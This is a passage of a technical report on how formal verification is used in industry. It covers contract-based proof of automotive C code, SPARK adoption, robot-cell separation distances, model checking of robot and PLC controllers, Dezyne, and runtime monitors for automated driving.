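The tool combines the contract and the code into proof obligations, formulas that must all be true if the code is correct. It typically works backwards from the postcondition and calculates what must have been true before each instruction. An automatic solver such as Z3 then tries to prove the formulas. For the pedal, the formulas cover three cases.

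| Case | Before the call | After the call |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sample, count below 3 | run equals count | Both are 1 higher, and count is at most 3 |
| Positive sample, count at 3 | run is at least 3 | run is 1 higher, and count is still 3 |
| Negative sample | Any permitted values | Both are 0 |

In each case, count still equals min(run, 3) afterwards, so the precondition holds again for the next call. If both variables start at 0, the result applies to any number of samples. Model checkers use the same induction, but here an engineer has supplied the invariant it needs.

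Suppose the programmer had written "at most 3" instead of "below 3" in the first rule. The solver would then have to prove that count + 1 is at most 3 whenever count is, which is false when count is 3. The fault appears only at the fourth positive sample in a row, so a tester who stops as soon as the pedal registers as pressed would miss it.

A weak contract can make a proof worthless. If the contract required only that a negative sample never counts as a press, a procedure that always reported "not pressed" would satisfy it.

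Code with loops usually needs loop invariants as well. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before the first round and remains true after every round. Suppose a loop adds up eight torque losses, each between 0 and 50. One suitable invariant is that after i rounds the total lies between 0 and 50 × i. This is true at the start, when the total and i are both 0, and it remains true because each round adds between 0 and 50. After eight rounds, the total must therefore lie between 0 and 400. The tool can check this reasoning easily, but it often cannot find the invariant by itself.

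### Scania's steering module

*Deductive Functional Verification of Safety-Critical Embedded C-Code* (Gurov, Lidström and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial of deductive verification by researchers from Scania and KTH. They used VCC, a verifier from Microsoft Research, on the software for a truck's backup power steering. The module had about 1,400 lines of C in ten functions and no loops.

| Requirements | Number |
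|---|---|
| In the module's document | 27 |
| Excluded because they belonged to another module | 6 |
| Excluded because they depended on other modules' output | 5 |
| Excluded because they concerned behaviour over time | 3 |
| In scope | 13 |
| Proved | 10 |

Nyberg and colleagues later put the number in scope at 14. In both accounts, the team proved ten and ran out of time for the rest.

VCC checked the whole module in 165 seconds, including 65 seconds for the hardest function. But the team had written about 700 lines of annotations, or one for every two lines of code. This took 1 to 1.5 person-months, not counting time spent formalising the requirements and learning the tool.

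The proofs revealed no functional errors in the code, but the requirements had flaws. Two of them contradicted each other when taken literally, because the engineers had meant them to apply in a particular order, and there were also gaps. According to Lidström's *Deductive verification of industrial automotive C code*, one requirement classed the truck as moving above 2 km/h and stationary below 1 km/h. Another activated the backup steering if the truck was moving and the main circuit had no flow. Under these rules alone, software that left the backup off at 1.5 km/h would pass.

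Much of the work went into the nine helper functions. The requirements described the module as a whole, so the researchers had to work out what each helper contributed and write a contract for it. They also had to annotate which memory each function could safely access. To avoid writing the helper contracts, they tried copying the helpers' code into the functions that called them, but after they had done this for just a few functions, some checks did not finish within hours.

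When a proof failed, VCC highlighted the unproved statement but did not show whether the code was wrong or the solver needed another annotation. Engineers who did not know how the tool worked would have struggled to tell which.

Lidström also reports that, in a comparison with testing, proof detected all ten planted faults. The slides don't include details of the method. A fault that breaks a proved requirement will always make the proof fail, so the result depends on whether the planted faults broke those requirements.

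The team could not prove that the next module, which calculated torque losses, kept the sum of several losses within a given interval. The code used floating-point numbers, which VCC could not handle, and loops that interpolated between values. The specification was mostly a flow chart and did not describe the module's intended behaviour or interface precisely enough. Better software could handle floating-point numbers, but the team would still have had to find out what the module was supposed to do.

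Nyberg and colleagues' third module was a small monitor that checked a safety-critical output of a larger module, to guard against unintended activation of a clutch. They proposed verifying monitors like this where the larger module is too complicated to prove correct.

### Getting a tool to write the contracts

The group later concentrated on Frama-C, which can prove contracts as well as calculate ranges, and on reducing annotation. *AutoDeduct* (Amilon, Gurov and colleagues, 2025) presents the first public prototype of a tool that writes the contracts for helper functions. An engineer supplies a contract only for the module's main function. The tool then works out what each helper must do for that contract to hold, and uses abstract interpretation to find the possible range of each variable.

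In the paper's example, a program reads a number, limits it to 10, squares it and stores the result. The tool infers a contract for the limiting function that requires the limit to be 10, because the program's only call uses that value. Adding a call with a limit of 20 would violate this contract, so the tool would have to infer a new one. Frama-C checks every inferred contract against the code, so a wrong contract can make a proof fail but cannot make incorrect code pass.

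AutoDeduct proved five requirements of the steering module in about 23 seconds without handwritten helper contracts. However, the researchers had first cut the module from about 1,400 lines to 123 and rewritten some of its pointers. The prototype could not infer loop invariants, and its inference of functional contracts did not support floating-point numbers. The torque module had loops and floating-point numbers, so the prototype still could not have handled it.

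Public funding has supported much of this work. *AVerT*, a project page from Sweden's innovation agency Vinnova, describes a project that Scania coordinated from 2018 to 2021 with 6.4 million kronor from the agency. The project dropped learning-based testing because of intellectual property issues and judged its results on Simulink models too demanding to maintain, but work on C code continued. Vinnova's *AVerT2* reports that a second project, which ran until November 2024, solved the problem of deriving a module's requirements from those of the whole system.

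The current project runs from July 2024 to July 2027. According to Digital Futures' *Open Sandbox*, a revised component can take months or years to reach vehicles, partly because of long test runs. The project aims to make AutoDeduct work incrementally as the software changes. Otherwise, each of Scania's weekly software changes could require new annotation.

In 2026, the group tried Frama-C on two more truck modules, one that warns of low steering fluid and one that blocks a gearbox when the motor might overspeed. All 166 proof obligations succeeded in about 23 seconds of processor time, according to *Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (Amilon, Sevenhuijsen and colleagues, 2026). Each module took a verification engineer about two weeks. The steering-fluid module has only 88 lines of C but needed 271 lines of specification, including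 contracts for the outside functions it calls.

These researchers describe functional specification and verification as a remaining bottleneck. The written requirements for the steering-fluid module were poor, so the team had to study the existing code to resolve ambiguities. They also point out that code can satisfy its contract and still call a function in another module that it shouldn't, so they built a separate checker that compares each module's calls to other modules with a permitted list.

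The 2026 proofs covered the latest versions of the two modules, but the researchers did them after Scania's engineers had written the code. None of these accounts describes proof as a regular step in Scania's production work. After about a decade of trials, the outcome is still "pilot only".

### An interpolation table at PSA

PSA's trial concerned a much smaller piece of production code, a function that calculates square roots. The car's computer could not use floating-point numbers, so the function looked up known values in a table and interpolated between them:

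Y = Ya + (X − Xa) × (Yb − Ya) / (Xb − Xa)

Here X is the input, and Xa and Xb are the nearest table entries below and above it, with square roots Ya and Yb. All values are in whole hundredths, so 30 stands for 0.30. If the table gives 50 as the root of 25 and 60 as the root of 36, the formula gives 50 + 5 × 10 / 11 for an input of 30. The division rounds down, so the answer is 54, or 0.54. The true root is about 0.548.

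*Proving properties of Discrete-Valued Functions using Deductive Proof* (Todorov, Taha and colleagues, 2019) first reports a successful Frama-C proof for a version of the code with eight table values. With the real table of 41 values, two of the 51 proof obligations failed. The harder one required showing that the code's 16-bit result always equalled the result of the mathematical formula, in which numbers have no size limit.

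The team then rewrote the function in SPARK, a language designed for proof, with help from AdaCore's Yannick Moy. SPARK let the solver treat each number as a fixed-length sequence of bits, as the processor does, and the proof succeeded for all 41 values.

Later, the team obtained a modified version of Frama-C that passed simpler formulas to the solvers, and it proved the two remaining obligations for the original C code. The standard version had described the division in a way that made the problem unnecessarily hard for the solvers, so the C language had not been the main obstacle.

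Todorov and colleagues acknowledge that they could have tested this function on all 10,001 possible inputs. They argue that proof becomes useful when such functions call one another, because the number of combinations multiplies. Proving even this very small function required help from tool developers. The work was a pilot, and there is no record of continued use at PSA.

### The levels of SPARK

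SPARK is a subset of Ada, a programming language from around 1980 designed for large, long-lived systems. SPARK leaves out features that make proof difficult and adds contracts. A tool called GNATprove checks the code.

Teams can choose how much to prove. SPARK users describe the choice with five levels, which build on one another.

| Level | What it establishes | Example in the pedal procedure |
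|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code stays within the SPARK subset | GNATprove accepts the procedure |
| Bronze | No variable is read before it has a value, and data flows as declared | The result always receives a value |
| Silver | No run-time errors can occur | The counter never exceeds 3 |
| Gold | Selected important properties hold | A negative sample never counts as a press |
| Platinum | The code meets its complete functional specification | The pedal is pressed exactly when at least the last three samples were positive |

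SPARK's Silver level offers much the same guarantee as a sound static analyser for C. It doesn't require a description of what the program is meant to do, although some functions need preconditions. The Gold and Platinum levels require that description, so their users face the same difficulty as Scania's researchers. A company that uses SPARK may therefore have proved a lot, or nothing, about whether a component does what it is meant to do.

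### What tests and reviewers still do

NVIDIA and AdaCore have published a process for developing SPARK software under ISO 26262, as a template for other companies to adapt. Elektor's *Ada and SPARK enter the automotive ISO-26262 market with NVIDIA* (2025) carried AdaCore's announcement in June 2025. The certification company TÜV SÜD reviewed the first version, but NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the process states that this review does not guarantee TÜV SÜD's acceptance and that the document does not represent either company's current internal process.

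The process combines proof with other evidence, as NVIDIA's *Unit Verification* sets out.

| Part of the software unit | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Code with formal requirements | A GNATprove run without warnings or unproved checks |
| Requirements in ordinary language | Tests, including boundary values, and inspection by a colleague |
| Assumptions that GNATprove accepts without proof | A written justification, peer review and tests |
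| Code that GNATprove does not prove | A written justification, another static analyser, review and tests |

Suppose a programmer tells GNATprove to assume that a sensor reading never exceeds 100. If the real sensor can return 120, GNATprove may accept code that fails. A reviewer therefore has to approve the assumption, and a test has to check it. The process also requires engineers to run the tests with contracts and assumptions switched on as run-time checks, so that even unproved contracts can catch errors.

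Proof can reduce testing. At ASIL D the process normally requires MC/DC coverage, but the coverage measure depends on which requirements remain unproved. If a team has proved all the requirements above ASIL B, its tests only have to exercise every statement and every outcome of each decision. If the only unproved requirements have no ASIL, the team does not have to measure coverage. The unit must also meet the process's rules for "clean" SPARK code.

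NVIDIA justifies this on the grounds that ISO 26262 recommends its coverage measures rather than requiring them, and that GNATprove covers all the formal requirements. An assessor would still have to accept this argument. If assessors do, proof saves some testing work, which it did not do in Scania's trials.

The process does not cover software units that mix Ada with C or C++, or the conversion of existing C code. It also excludes concurrency, where several tasks run at once, and therefore data races.

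### How much SPARK is in production

Zenseact, which develops software for driver assistance and automated driving, investigated several formal methods in 2018 and chose SPARK, according to the AdaCore case study. It uses SPARK for its most critical components, at ASIL D, and C++ for those at ASIL A and B. Each requirement for a SPARK component corresponds to one contract, and the tools recheck the contracts as the code changes.

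The case study quotes a Zenseact developer, Tamatea McGlinn, but AdaCore wrote and published it. It gives no figures for the amount of SPARK code, the number of proved requirements or the effort involved. It describes formal verification as "strongly recommended" for ASIL C and D, when ISO 26262 only recommends it. Independent evidence is limited. Vinnova's *Automatically Assessing Correctness of Autonomous Vehicles Auto-CAV* confirms that Zenseact led a research project on formal methods from 2018 to 2022, but this does not show that the company used them in production.

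For NVIDIA, the company's own statements support part of what AdaCore claims.

| Claim | Source | Other support |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA uses Ada and SPARK in certain firmware | NVIDIA | AdaCore quotes an NVIDIA manager on the benefits |
| NVIDIA chose SPARK for some of the most critical parts of its software for cars | AdaCore | NVIDIA published the joint process |
| Zenseact uses SPARK for ASIL D components | AdaCore, quoting a Zenseact developer | Zenseact led a research project on formal methods |

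Sundaram makes the statement about firmware in *Maximum Security Vision*, a post on NVIDIA's blog. The post also mentions savings of nearly 40% in cost and time, but this figure comes from a consultancy's study, not from NVIDIA's measurements of its own car software. In AdaCore's *Investing in SPARK*, the NVIDIA manager James Xu gives the absence of run-time errors (SPARK's Silver level) as a main reason for choosing the language. NVIDIA has also announced that its car operating system, DriveOS 6.0, conforms to ASIL D, but this doesn't show how much of the system engineers have proved.

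The two companies' use of SPARK best fits the "niche use" category. They have reportedly adopted it for ongoing product development, but only for particular components. The evidence for Zenseact's classification comes almost entirely from AdaCore.

### Why starting again was easier

Zenseact decided to rewrite whole components in SPARK rather than link SPARK code to its existing C++. McGlinn explains that the company had once expected to follow ISO 26262's recommendations for ASIL C and D in C++, but found the language too complex. In a mixed component, the C++ parts would still have needed separate verification.

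Writing in SPARK instead of C removes some of the annotation work. A SPARK programmer can declare that the pedal counter runs from 0 to 3, and GNATprove then applies that range everywhere. In C, the counter would be an ordinary integer, and the contracts would have to repeat its range. Similarly, Gurov and colleagues often had to add annotations to show that yes/no variables and lists of named options stayed within their intended values, because C stores both as integers that can take other values. SPARK also restricts pointers, which reduces the need for annotations about memory.

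When the contract is written probably matters even more. A programmer who writes the code and its contract together knows what the function is meant to do, and can simplify the code if a proof fails. Scania's researchers had to work out what other people's code was meant to do, and they aimed to verify it without changing it. Zenseact also built a team for this work and bought tools that the vendor had already qualified for ISO 26262, whereas Scania's researchers used VCC, a research tool.

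McGlinn found that C++ programmers learned SPARK's syntax quickly but needed a lot of practice to write contracts. Some engineers enjoyed the proofs as puzzles and chose to work on them, which may be hard to reproduce at a company where engineers have less choice over their assignments.

The comparison is also uneven because Scania's researchers published their failures and the hours they spent, while AdaCore published a customer's success without measurements. Annotating old C eventually worked on Scania's two small modules in 2026, and PSA's C function passed once the tool improved. The evidence favours SPARK for a new or small critical component with clear requirements. SPARK offers little help with the millions of lines of C that carmakers already have, since rewriting them would cost far more than annotating a few modules.

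### Verified kernels and compilers

A proof about source code also depends on the software around it. If another program overwrites the pedal counter, or the compiler translates the procedure incorrectly, the car can misbehave even though the proof is correct. Two well-known projects address these weaknesses.

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the central program that keeps other programs apart and controls their access to memory. Its developers spent many person-years proving that its C code meets its specification. The Chinese carmaker NIO has developed a vehicle operating system, SkyOS, with a kernel based on seL4. But the proof applies only to particular configurations of seL4, and it does not automatically cover changes that a carmaker makes. To establish that a verified kernel runs in NIO's cars, one would need to know which version they contain and whether a proof covers that version.

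AbsInt sells CompCert, a C compiler whose developers proved that the instructions it generates preserve the behaviour of the source program. The German engine maker MTU has used it for the control software of emergency generators in nuclear power plants. This is close to engine control in a vehicle, but it does not show that any carmaker compiles production software with CompCert. To adopt it, a carmaker would need a version for each family of processors in its ECUs and would have to persuade its suppliers to use the same compiler.

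## Industrial robots and machine controllers

Safety in a robot cell depends mainly on independent safety functions, which can stop the arm before it reaches a person even if the robot's program is faulty.

### How a robot cell protects people

The oldest safety method is to keep people away from the robot. Chemweno (2020) notes in *Orienting safety assurance* that caging a robot works for repetitive jobs but is harder where the task needs dexterity or judgement. A fence encloses most of a typical cell, and a light curtain often covers the opening where workers load parts. When something interrupts a beam, a safety controller makes the robot brake and then cuts power to its motors.

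The signals normally travel over two channels, and the controller stops the robot if the signals on them differ. A broken wire therefore causes an unnecessary stop rather than leaving the worker unprotected. Texas Instruments (2022), which sells chips for robot controllers, explains that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required this kind of design, in which no single fault may disable a safety function.

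Another safety function limits the robot's speed. Two joints can each stay within their own limits and together still move the tool too fast, so the function has to calculate the tool's speed from all the joints. The automation company B&R has sold ready-made software blocks for this since 2011, as it describes in *The taming of the robot*. The certification company TÜV has certified them, and B&R advertises that customers can use them on different robots without certifying them again.

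Some robots work without a fence. According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, a robot may share a space with people if it stands still while they are near, lets them guide it by hand, keeps its distance, or limits the force of any contact. Companies typically set one constant speed that would be acceptable in the worst possible collision at that workplace, so the robot is slow even when nobody is around. Avoiding this slowness is the main reason to have the robot measure and keep its distance instead.

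### How far away a person has to be

Keeping a distance is called speed and separation monitoring. A sensor measures where people are, and the robot must stop if anyone comes closer than the protective separation distance. The appendix to Fraunhofer's *User Manual* (2021), for a tool that plans robot cells, gives the formula:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The first three terms are the distances that the person and the robot travel before the robot stops. Suppose the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the robot moves towards the person at 1 m/s, the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot takes another 0.3 seconds to stop.

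| Term | Meaning | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | Robot's movement during the reaction time | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 m |
| S_s | Robot's movement while braking | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 m |
| Total | | | 0.89 m |

The third row uses half the robot's speed because it assumes that the robot brakes evenly and so averages half its starting speed. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm* makes the same simplification. The other terms are safety margins: C covers how far a hand or arm can reach in before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r cover errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. If the margins total 0.2 metres, the robot must begin stopping when the person is 1.09 metres away.

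Most of the distance comes from the person's movement. Halving the robot's speed would shorten the distance by only about 12 centimetres if the stopping time stayed the same, whereas halving the stopping time would shorten it by about 31. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres.

A calculated separation distance is only as reliable as its inputs. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of just 0.236 metres, before sensor margins, for a robot arm that moves at 5 m/s and stops within 0.1 seconds and 50 millimetres. But a robot braking evenly from 5 m/s would travel 250 millimetres in 0.1 seconds. Stopping within 50 millimetres in that time implies a starting speed of about 1 m/s, so these inputs could not all apply at once.

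The formula for a light curtain is simpler because engineers measure from the nearest point the robot can reach, so they don't have to add the robot's movement. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives the minimum distance as S = K·T + C, where K is the person's assumed speed and T is the total stopping time. For a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, C is 8 × (30 − 14) = 128 millimetres. With the same assumed speed and stopping time as before, the curtain must stand at least 640 + 128 = 768 millimetres from that point.

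Both formulas are short proofs that the robot stops before it touches the person, provided every number is a true upper limit. The arithmetic is easy to check, but the stopping time is hard to determine because it depends on the robot's speed, load and arm extension. Fraunhofer explains that manufacturers usually publish braking data at 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum for each of these variables, or 27 combinations per joint. The data often cover only the first three or four joints, and engineers normally have to enter the values by hand.

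They then test the finished cell. The European project COVR published a protocol, *Test 3D Safety Sensors in Speed and Separation Monitoring Cobot Applications*, that uses a high-speed camera to check whether the robot keeps its distance from people. Analysing the program could not replace that measurement, because worn brakes or a heavier gripper can make the robot take longer to stop even when the code is unchanged.

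### A paint robot's high-voltage controller

Other dangers depend more on software. Some paint robots charge the paint to 50,000 to 100,000 volts so that it sticks to the earthed workpiece, such as a car body. A spark can start a fire. In *Safety Assurance of a High Voltage Controller for an Industrial Robotic System*, Murray, Anisi and colleagues (2020) applied model checking to the software that controls this voltage, with support from a research group at the robot maker ABB.

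An earlier version of the controller had passed its normal tests but still contained errors that appeared only when events happened in a particular order. If the controller's 24-volt supply failed while high voltage was on, the software did not switch off the signal that drives the high-voltage generator. When the supply came back, the voltage rose without anyone requesting it, until a separate limit check stopped it. Sometimes the controller froze instead, and the high voltage stayed on until somebody reset the controller. In another case, the controller kept reporting that the supply was missing after it had returned.

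ABB had already corrected these errors. The researchers wanted to confirm the corrections and see whether other sequences of events could cause similar trouble. They translated the controller's C++ code by hand into a state diagram and checked five properties with two tools.

| Property | Simulink Design Verifier | RoboTool |
|---|---|---|
| The actual voltage is zero exactly when the requested voltage is zero | Proved | Proved |
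| The drive signal is zero whenever the 24-volt supply is off | Proved | Proved |
| The requested voltage is zero whenever the 24-volt supply is off | Proved | Proved |
| The controller can never get stuck | Not supported | Proved |
| The controller can reach every state in the diagram | Proved | Proved |

RoboTool, from the University of York, is designed for robots. Both tools typically took two to three minutes to run on a laptop. The researchers considered this fine for a single check but potentially too slow for engineers who want to rerun it while debugging.

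The researchers expected most engineers to find Simulink Design Verifier easier because it works like the simulation software they already use. RoboTool has simple commands for standard checks, such as whether the controller can get stuck, but users have to write other properties in CSP, a mathematical notation for communicating processes. The researchers found this difficult at first, but they kept discovering better ways to use RoboTool and judged it the stronger choice for experienced users.

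The proofs covered less than the table suggests. To keep the analysis fast, the RoboTool model treated voltages as either on or off, and the Simulink model used arbitrary values for the transformer. The first property would also hold if the operator requested 50,000 volts and the controller produced 90,000. The team checked only the corrected software, so the study couldn't show that the method would have caught the original errors.

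In *Safety assurance of an industrial robotic control system using hardware/software co-verification*, Murray, Sirevåg and colleagues (2022) strengthened the first property to require that the actual voltage settles at the requested value. This depends on the hardware as well as the software, so the team modelled the hardware in Simulink and the software in RoboTool's notation. They verified in Simulink that the hardware settles as required, and used that result when they checked the complete property with RoboTool's model checker.

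An ABB engineer who had supported the first study co-wrote a poster on the work for a York industry exhibition in October 2022. The controller has since become a standard example for researchers. *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses a high-voltage controller with a fire risk as one of four case studies. Its method turns requirements written in fixed English patterns into formal properties, sends each to a suitable tool, and adds the results to the robot's safety argument. The checks can rerun automatically if the software model changes. But nothing published indicates that ABB made any of this part of its own development process, so the paint-robot work counts as "pilot only".

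### Programs that coordinate a cell

Programs for robots and PLCs can also contain errors that appear only with certain timing. Suppose two welding robots share two areas, and each must reserve an area before entering it. If robot A reserves the left area and waits for the right one, while robot B has reserved the right and waits for the left, neither can continue. If each robot completes its first reservation in a few milliseconds, the two may work together for months before this happens. A model checker finds the error at once because it tries every order of events.

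Such a standstill is mainly a financial problem. *Model Checking Industrial Robot Systems* (Weißmann, Bedenk and colleagues, 2011), which has a co-author from Audi, points out that errors which damage machines or stop production are extremely expensive, and that companies spend a lot on testing programs in advance. The researchers applied the model checker SPIN to robot and controller programs. In an Austrian project with a co-author from the automation company Festo, Griesmayer, Bloem and colleagues let programmers write properties directly in the control code of a robotic handling system. Their software translated the code into Java, and an existing model checker for Java verified the critical properties efficiently. Neither Audi nor Festo appears to have reported any further use.

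Much of the research on PLCs has tried to make model checking easier to use. *Direct Model Checking of PLC Programs in IL*, a paper from RWTH Aachen University, reported that industry still didn't use the technique, and attributed this to translating PLC programs into the languages of general model checkers. An engineer might then get a counterexample with variables that aren't in the original program. The Aachen tool analysed the PLC code directly and reported errors in the same language.

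In *Applying model checking to industrial-sized PLC programs*, Fernández Adiego, Darvas and colleagues (2015) automated the translation. Darvas's doctoral thesis describes a process that hides the mathematics from the engineer and removes the parts of the program that cannot affect the property being checked. The work took place largely at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, which used the resulting tool on its own control programs and later released it as open source. CERN's use of the tool comes closer to niche use than the work with Audi and Festo, but CERN owns and operates its machines for decades, and a firm that builds a cell and hands it over has less to gain from a reusable model.

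### Modelling the person

A person in a robot cell is harder to model than a conveyor. Researchers have tried either assuming the worst about where the person might go or estimating what people are likely to do.

Under the worst-case approach, the controller calculates every position the robot and the person could reach before the robot stops. Suppose the robot can complete its next small movement and then stop within 0.15 seconds. In that time, a hand moving at 1.6 m/s can travel 0.24 metres. If the robot moves at most 0.15 metres towards the hand, the two cannot meet as long as they start more than 0.39 metres apart. The robot may make the movement if the hand is farther away than that, and must brake otherwise. The controller repeats the calculation before each movement.

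*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) reports that methods of this kind let a robot keep working with a person only about 0.2 metres away. But they need continuous measurements of the person's whole posture, and the paper notes that industrial cells usually have only a light curtain that stops the robot. The proof is sound only if the cameras never lose sight of an arm, so the company would have to get a much more complicated sensor system certified. It has no reason to pay for that if its production line gains little from having people so close.

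The other approach is statistical model checking, in which a tool runs many random simulations and estimates how often a property fails. If 3,000 simulated shifts pass without a collision, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. This scales better than exhaustive search, but showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million simulations without a collision. The simulated people would also have to behave like real ones. *Statistical Model Checking of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2020) applies the method to people working with robots and describes earlier work that used it to estimate the performance of transport robots in an industrial plant. Neither approach has a documented industrial user who kept it after the research ended.

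### ROS and timed automata

Robots that run ROS, the open-source middleware, have another source of timing errors. Suppose a camera program publishes an image every 50 milliseconds, and an obstacle detector normally needs 40 milliseconds to process each one. If a complicated scene raises this to 60 milliseconds, 20 images arrive each second but the detector processes fewer than 17. A queue with room for ten images fills up after about three seconds, and the system starts to lose images. A test with simple scenes would not reveal this.

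Timed automata, the state diagrams with clocks that Scania used for its fuel-level software, suit this problem well. *Formal Modeling and Verification of Publisher-Subscriber Paradigm in ROS 2* (2024) provides ready-made automata for publishers and subscribers, which the engineer connects into a network and checks with Uppaal. Its example is the Kobuki, a small mobile robot that an earlier group had also modelled in Uppaal to verify that messages never get lost. Researchers keep trying other notations. *Modelling and Model-Checking a ROS2 Multi-Robot System using Timed Rebeca* (2025) covers several robots at once, and *AS2FM* (2025) applies statistical model checking to ROS 2.

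The European project VALU3S intended the technique for an industrial inspection robot. According to VALU3S's *Model-Based Formal Specification and Verification of Robotic Systems*, engineers first correct a timed-automata model until it meets the requirements, then write the software to match the model and monitor the running software for deviations. The monitoring matters because the proof covers the model, not the ROS code. VALU3S lists drawbacks, including that the model must stay small, that missing requirements go unnoticed, and that engineers get little guidance on choosing a notation. It classifies the method as one for laboratory use.

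The record for ROS is therefore a series of pilots over almost a decade. The Kobuki is a convenient example because anyone can obtain its software, but results on a research robot provide little evidence about whether a manufacturer would maintain such a model for each new release.

### Checking programs built from blocks

The Italian company Robotizr has a platform that generates a robot arm's program from visual blocks that factory workers arrange on a tablet. The workers don't need to know how to program, so they may not notice a mistake that a specialist would. *Robotizr and AI-MATTERS* (2025), by the research institute FBK, describes how the institute helped build automatic checks into the platform.

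The new software translates the blocks into a mathematical model. FBK's model checker nuXmv and its code analyser Kratos then check for unsafe movements, anomalies and blocks that can never run. For example, if a worker places "open gripper" after a loop that never ends, the tool can warn that the gripper will never open. The worker sees the warning while still arranging the blocks.

This design avoids several problems that held back other trials. The platform has a limited set of blocks with known meanings, so nobody has to build a model by hand. Robotizr can define what counts as an unreachable block or an unsafe movement once for all its customers, so the worker never has to write a specification. Static analysers similarly come with a built-in rule against division by zero.

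FBK calls the results measurable but gives no figures for errors found, false alarms or analysis time, and it had an interest in making its own service look good. Robotizr plans to add checks that run while the robot is operating, which suggests that it intends to keep the technology. When the project was announced in December 2025, it was a promising pilot. It will count as niche use if the checks stay in the product through several releases.

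### Dezyne and its industrial users

The strongest evidence of lasting use comes from Dezyne, a tool for machine software in general, made by the Dutch company Verum. Engineers write their control logic in a special language. Dezyne checks that logic and then generates C or C++ code from it, so the engineers don't have to keep a separate model up to date.

A Dezyne program consists of components connected by interfaces. An interface specifies which messages two components may exchange and in what order. *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simplified cruise control whose interface to the driver has three states.

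| State | What the driver can do | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled | Enable the cruise control | It becomes enabled |
| Enabled | Set a speed | It becomes active, or the request fails |
| Active | Disable the cruise control, or press a pedal | It becomes disabled, or goes back to enabled |

The interface doesn't specify when a request to set a speed fails. In this example, the component that implements the interface rejects the request whenever the driver is pressing a pedal. The programmer can also mark situations as illegal, such as when the throttle control is active while the driver presses a pedal. Dezyne translates all of this into the input language of a model checker, which proves within a few seconds that the component never reaches an illegal situation, never gets stuck and always follows its interface.

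Dezyne can check components one at a time because each component relies only on its neighbours' interfaces. In the example, the pedal sensor and the throttle control are written in another language. Dezyne assumes they follow their interfaces, and their programmers are responsible for ensuring this.

Dezyne doesn't support fractional numbers or time limits. It could prove that a robot always receives a stop command after someone crosses a light curtain, but not that the robot stops within 0.3 seconds or 0.89 metres.

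Chiari and colleagues interviewed seven engineers at companies that use Dezyne, including ASML, Philips and Thermo Fisher. These firms make chip-production machines, medical equipment and scientific instruments, and are not mainly robot makers. But like robot cells, their machines have many moving parts and sensors that have to exchange messages in the right order.

The engineers reported better code where software meets hardware and less effort spent looking for defects. One recalled that testers had needed a long time to reproduce a failure. The largest changes came at the design stage, when engineers had to think harder about what the system should do. All seven found complex algorithms difficult to express. They split components that were too large to verify, and one engineer said that the smaller parts could then be verified in minutes. Four of the seven considered the approach scalable,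 although the group named scalability as a priority for researchers, perhaps because splitting components takes time.

Five of the seven believed that engineers can assess the quality of a complex system without formal methods, compared with 42% of the specialists in a 2020 survey. Yet all seven believed that formal methods bring products to market sooner.

One of the paper's authors works for Verum, and Verum's management proposed the participants. Chiari and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may have excluded less enthusiastic users, and they call the comparison with the 2020 survey purely indicative. Seven interviews can't show how many companies tried Dezyne and gave it up. But the participants used it daily on critical parts of real products, which is enough to count as niche use.

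### Why robot makers report so little

This is partly because integrators can buy the most critical functions already certified. When a company connects a certified light curtain to a certified safety controller, the assessor checks whether the company chose, placed and wired them correctly. A proof about the robot's main program wouldn't show this, and the safety standards don't require one.

The safety functions are small, which makes them easy to verify but also easy to test and review. A function that stops the robot when any of six inputs changes has only 64 combinations of inputs, so an engineer can try them all. Proof offers more when the order of events matters, as in the paint robot, where ordinary testing had missed ABB's errors.

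The published record is hard to interpret because manufacturers are secretive, and some may well run static analysers or model checkers on their safety software every day without publishing anything about it. The paint-robot study exists because ABB gave outsiders access, so it shows what was possible at ABB, not what other manufacturers do.

Frequent changes are probably the larger obstacle to verifying the programs that integrators write. Each cell has its own layout, grippers and sensors, and a new product can change all of them. Even the number of times a laser scanner repeats its scan before reporting an object affects the safe distance. An integrator who builds a cell once would have to pay for a model that nobody else can use. Robotizr and Verum avoid this expense because the same checks work for every program their customers write.

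The need for software verification may still grow. Murray and colleagues report that robot makers increasingly move safety functions from relays and circuits into software. Humanoid robots are harder to make safe, because an arm bolted to the floor can brake and lose power safely, whereas a walking robot may fall on someone. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* describes surrounding a humanoid with conventional sensors and a safety controller that engineers can assess by established methods. The robot's own reaction remains uncertified. How quickly it stops depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride, so the researchers could only measure its stops and position a light curtain based on the longest one they observed.

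## Automated driving: checked rules around learned components

Driverless cars, like humanoid robots, run on software that nobody can prove correct as a whole. Neural networks usually turn the data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a list of objects, and increasingly they also plan the car's path. Developers can still put a small component between the planner and the brakes and prove properties of that component.

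### A small monitor beside a large planner

A runtime monitor is a small component that watches a running system and intervenes when a stated condition fails. Suppose a planner proposes a new acceleration ten times a second. The monitor calculates whether the car could apply that acceleration and still avoid a collision by braking afterwards. If so, the monitor passes the command on. Otherwise it sends a simple safe command, usually to brake.

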